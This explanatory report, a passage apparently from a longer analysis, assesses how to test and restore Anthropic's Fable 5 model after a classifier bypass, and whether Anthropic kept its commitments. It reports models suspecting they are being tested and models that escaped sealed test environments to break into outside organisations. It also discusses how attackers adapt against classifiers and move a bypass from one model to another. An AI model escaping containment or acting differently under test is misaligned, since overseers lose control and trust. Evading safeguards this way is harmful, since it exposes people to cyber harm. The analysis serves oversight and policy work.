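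A test should also report what each successful attempt produced, so that readers can judge whether it was harmful. Anthropic says the few answers that still get past its new classifier are harmless. If that is right, an attacker could succeed by the tester's count and gain nothing.

### Attackers who learn from each block

The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Real attackers change their wording after a block, so their later attempts may do better than their first. They can also reuse a wording that works or give it to other people. A low average success rate then offers little protection, because protection depends mainly on how long it takes someone to find the first wording that works reliably.

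The tester's attempts may not be independent either. If the 300 prompts are rewordings of ten basic ideas, and all versions of one idea tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to ten attempts than to 300. Ten attempts without a success show only that the rate is below about 26%.

The same problem can also make a patch look weaker than it is. If the classifier recognises the technique in every wording, an attacker's hundredth try is no more likely to work than the first, and the 63% figure is much too high. Red-teamers who adapt after each block can distinguish these cases, which a fixed set of prompts can't do. They can also report how many hours they needed to get past the patch, along with the percentage of attempts blocked.

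Tests of the model's own refusals are also less reliable because the model may recognise them as tests. Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of the two 5.2 models than in those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. This should matter less for the classifiers, which are separate systems.

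Account bans help by limiting retries. Suppose the developer bans an account after five attempts and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. One account then gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success, and making 100 attempts takes 20 accounts. If each of the 19 replacements takes two days to obtain, the bans add 38 days.

A patient attacker still has the same 63% chance, and a group with many accounts reaches it sooner. Bans also work only if the developer notices the attempts, and attackers can practise on other models. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, that the safeguards match Fable 5's except that they permit some work on flaws in source code. An attacker might therefore develop a bypass on Opus 5 and try it on Fable 5, so Anthropic would need to count suspicious attempts across all its models.

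### Conditions for a sound rule

No source sets out a complete rule for restoring a withdrawn model, so the conditions below are inferences from what Anthropic and the government did in June and from the research on patches. They apply only to a bypass serious enough to justify withdrawal. If the Amazon finding gave attackers nothing, as Anthropic maintains, Fable 5 needed no patch before it returned.

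The first condition is that the fix must pass a retest against the bypass and its variants, with the pass mark chosen beforehand. Peng and colleagues found that retraining worked less well on variants, so testing only the original bypass can make a fix look better than it is. Anthropic's published figure covers only the reported technique. The pass mark should depend on how many tries an attacker is likely to get and how much harm one success could do.

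Someone should also remeasure the capability gain, because both the bypassed model and its rivals may have changed. The comparison has to include previously unknown flaws. On 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3%, a fairly small gap. But Anthropic also says that every other frontier model tested by an unnamed security firm missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. A comparison limited to known flaws might miss much of that advantage.

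The gain from a bypass can also shrink while a model is offline. Asokan mentions that a report published shortly before the controls ended rated the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on a par with Mythos. She doesn't describe the report's tests, and CAISI had put another Chinese model about eight months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. But if the report were right about cyber skills, a bypass of Fable 5 would add little whether or not the patch worked. Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters it was unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker guardrails.

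Monitoring needs to be working before the model returns, since any patch may miss variants of the bypass. Anthropic already stored Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, but on 30 June it was still creating the team that would watch for bypass reports around the clock. Clymer and colleagues' safety case suggests a stricter condition, that the developer has practised its response and can show that the response would be complete before the risk became too high.

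The fix also has to leave the model useful. Anthropic didn't say how many extra false positives its patch caused, so outsiders can't judge whether the increase was reasonable. A developer could report how often the new classifier interrupts programmers and security staff, the people it affects most. Spencer Fane advises customers' lawyers to settle in advance whether it counts as a material change in the service if government-mandated safeguards block more harmless work. A limit on false positives would give those customers some protection, although an urgent need to restore access might justify exceeding it for a few weeks.

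Finally, someone other than the developer should run the tests and publish the results. CAISI's role in June partly met this requirement. Adding a second tester from outside the department that controls the licence would be better, particularly when the government and the developer are already in dispute.

### Did Anthropic keep its commitments?

The public evidence from the months after the return mostly favours Anthropic, but it covers only a few of the promises. The strongest endorsement came from Lutnick, who said in a 2 September interview, reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), that the administration trusted Anthropic and that the company had "done what we asked". He was in a position to know, but the remark was general and he had a political interest in presenting the dispute as a success.

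The promise of early access is the easiest to track. Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, said the US government and outside evaluators had reviewed the 5.2 models and given feedback before their November launch, according to Hindustan Times. Help Net Security names three outside testers: UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design. Penn also said the company had lengthened its testing. She didn't say how long officials had access or whether they tested the models' safeguards as well as their capabilities. Safeguard testing is the part of the promise that matters most for bypasses.

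Anthropic also made visible progress towards a common industry standard. It published its draft severity scale in July, and the Frontier Model Forum followed with a similar framework in November. Anthropic's promises to notify officials of bypasses, share new safeguards and pay for joint research concern private dealings with the government, so it could have kept or broken them without the public knowing.

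Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off and had broken into outside organisations, a harder test of the promise to detect security risks proactively. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular had noticed anomalous activity in those environments before 23 July. They complained that Anthropic's reply to their letter of 10 August had not addressed the question.

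No user had persuaded the models to do something they would normally refuse, so these incidents were not safeguard bypasses. It is unclear whether a break-in by a model acting on its own counts as the "malicious activity" that Anthropic agreed to report, because the detailed terms aren't public. Lutnick praised the company several weeks after Congress began asking about the incidents, so he apparently didn't regard them as a reason to restore the controls.
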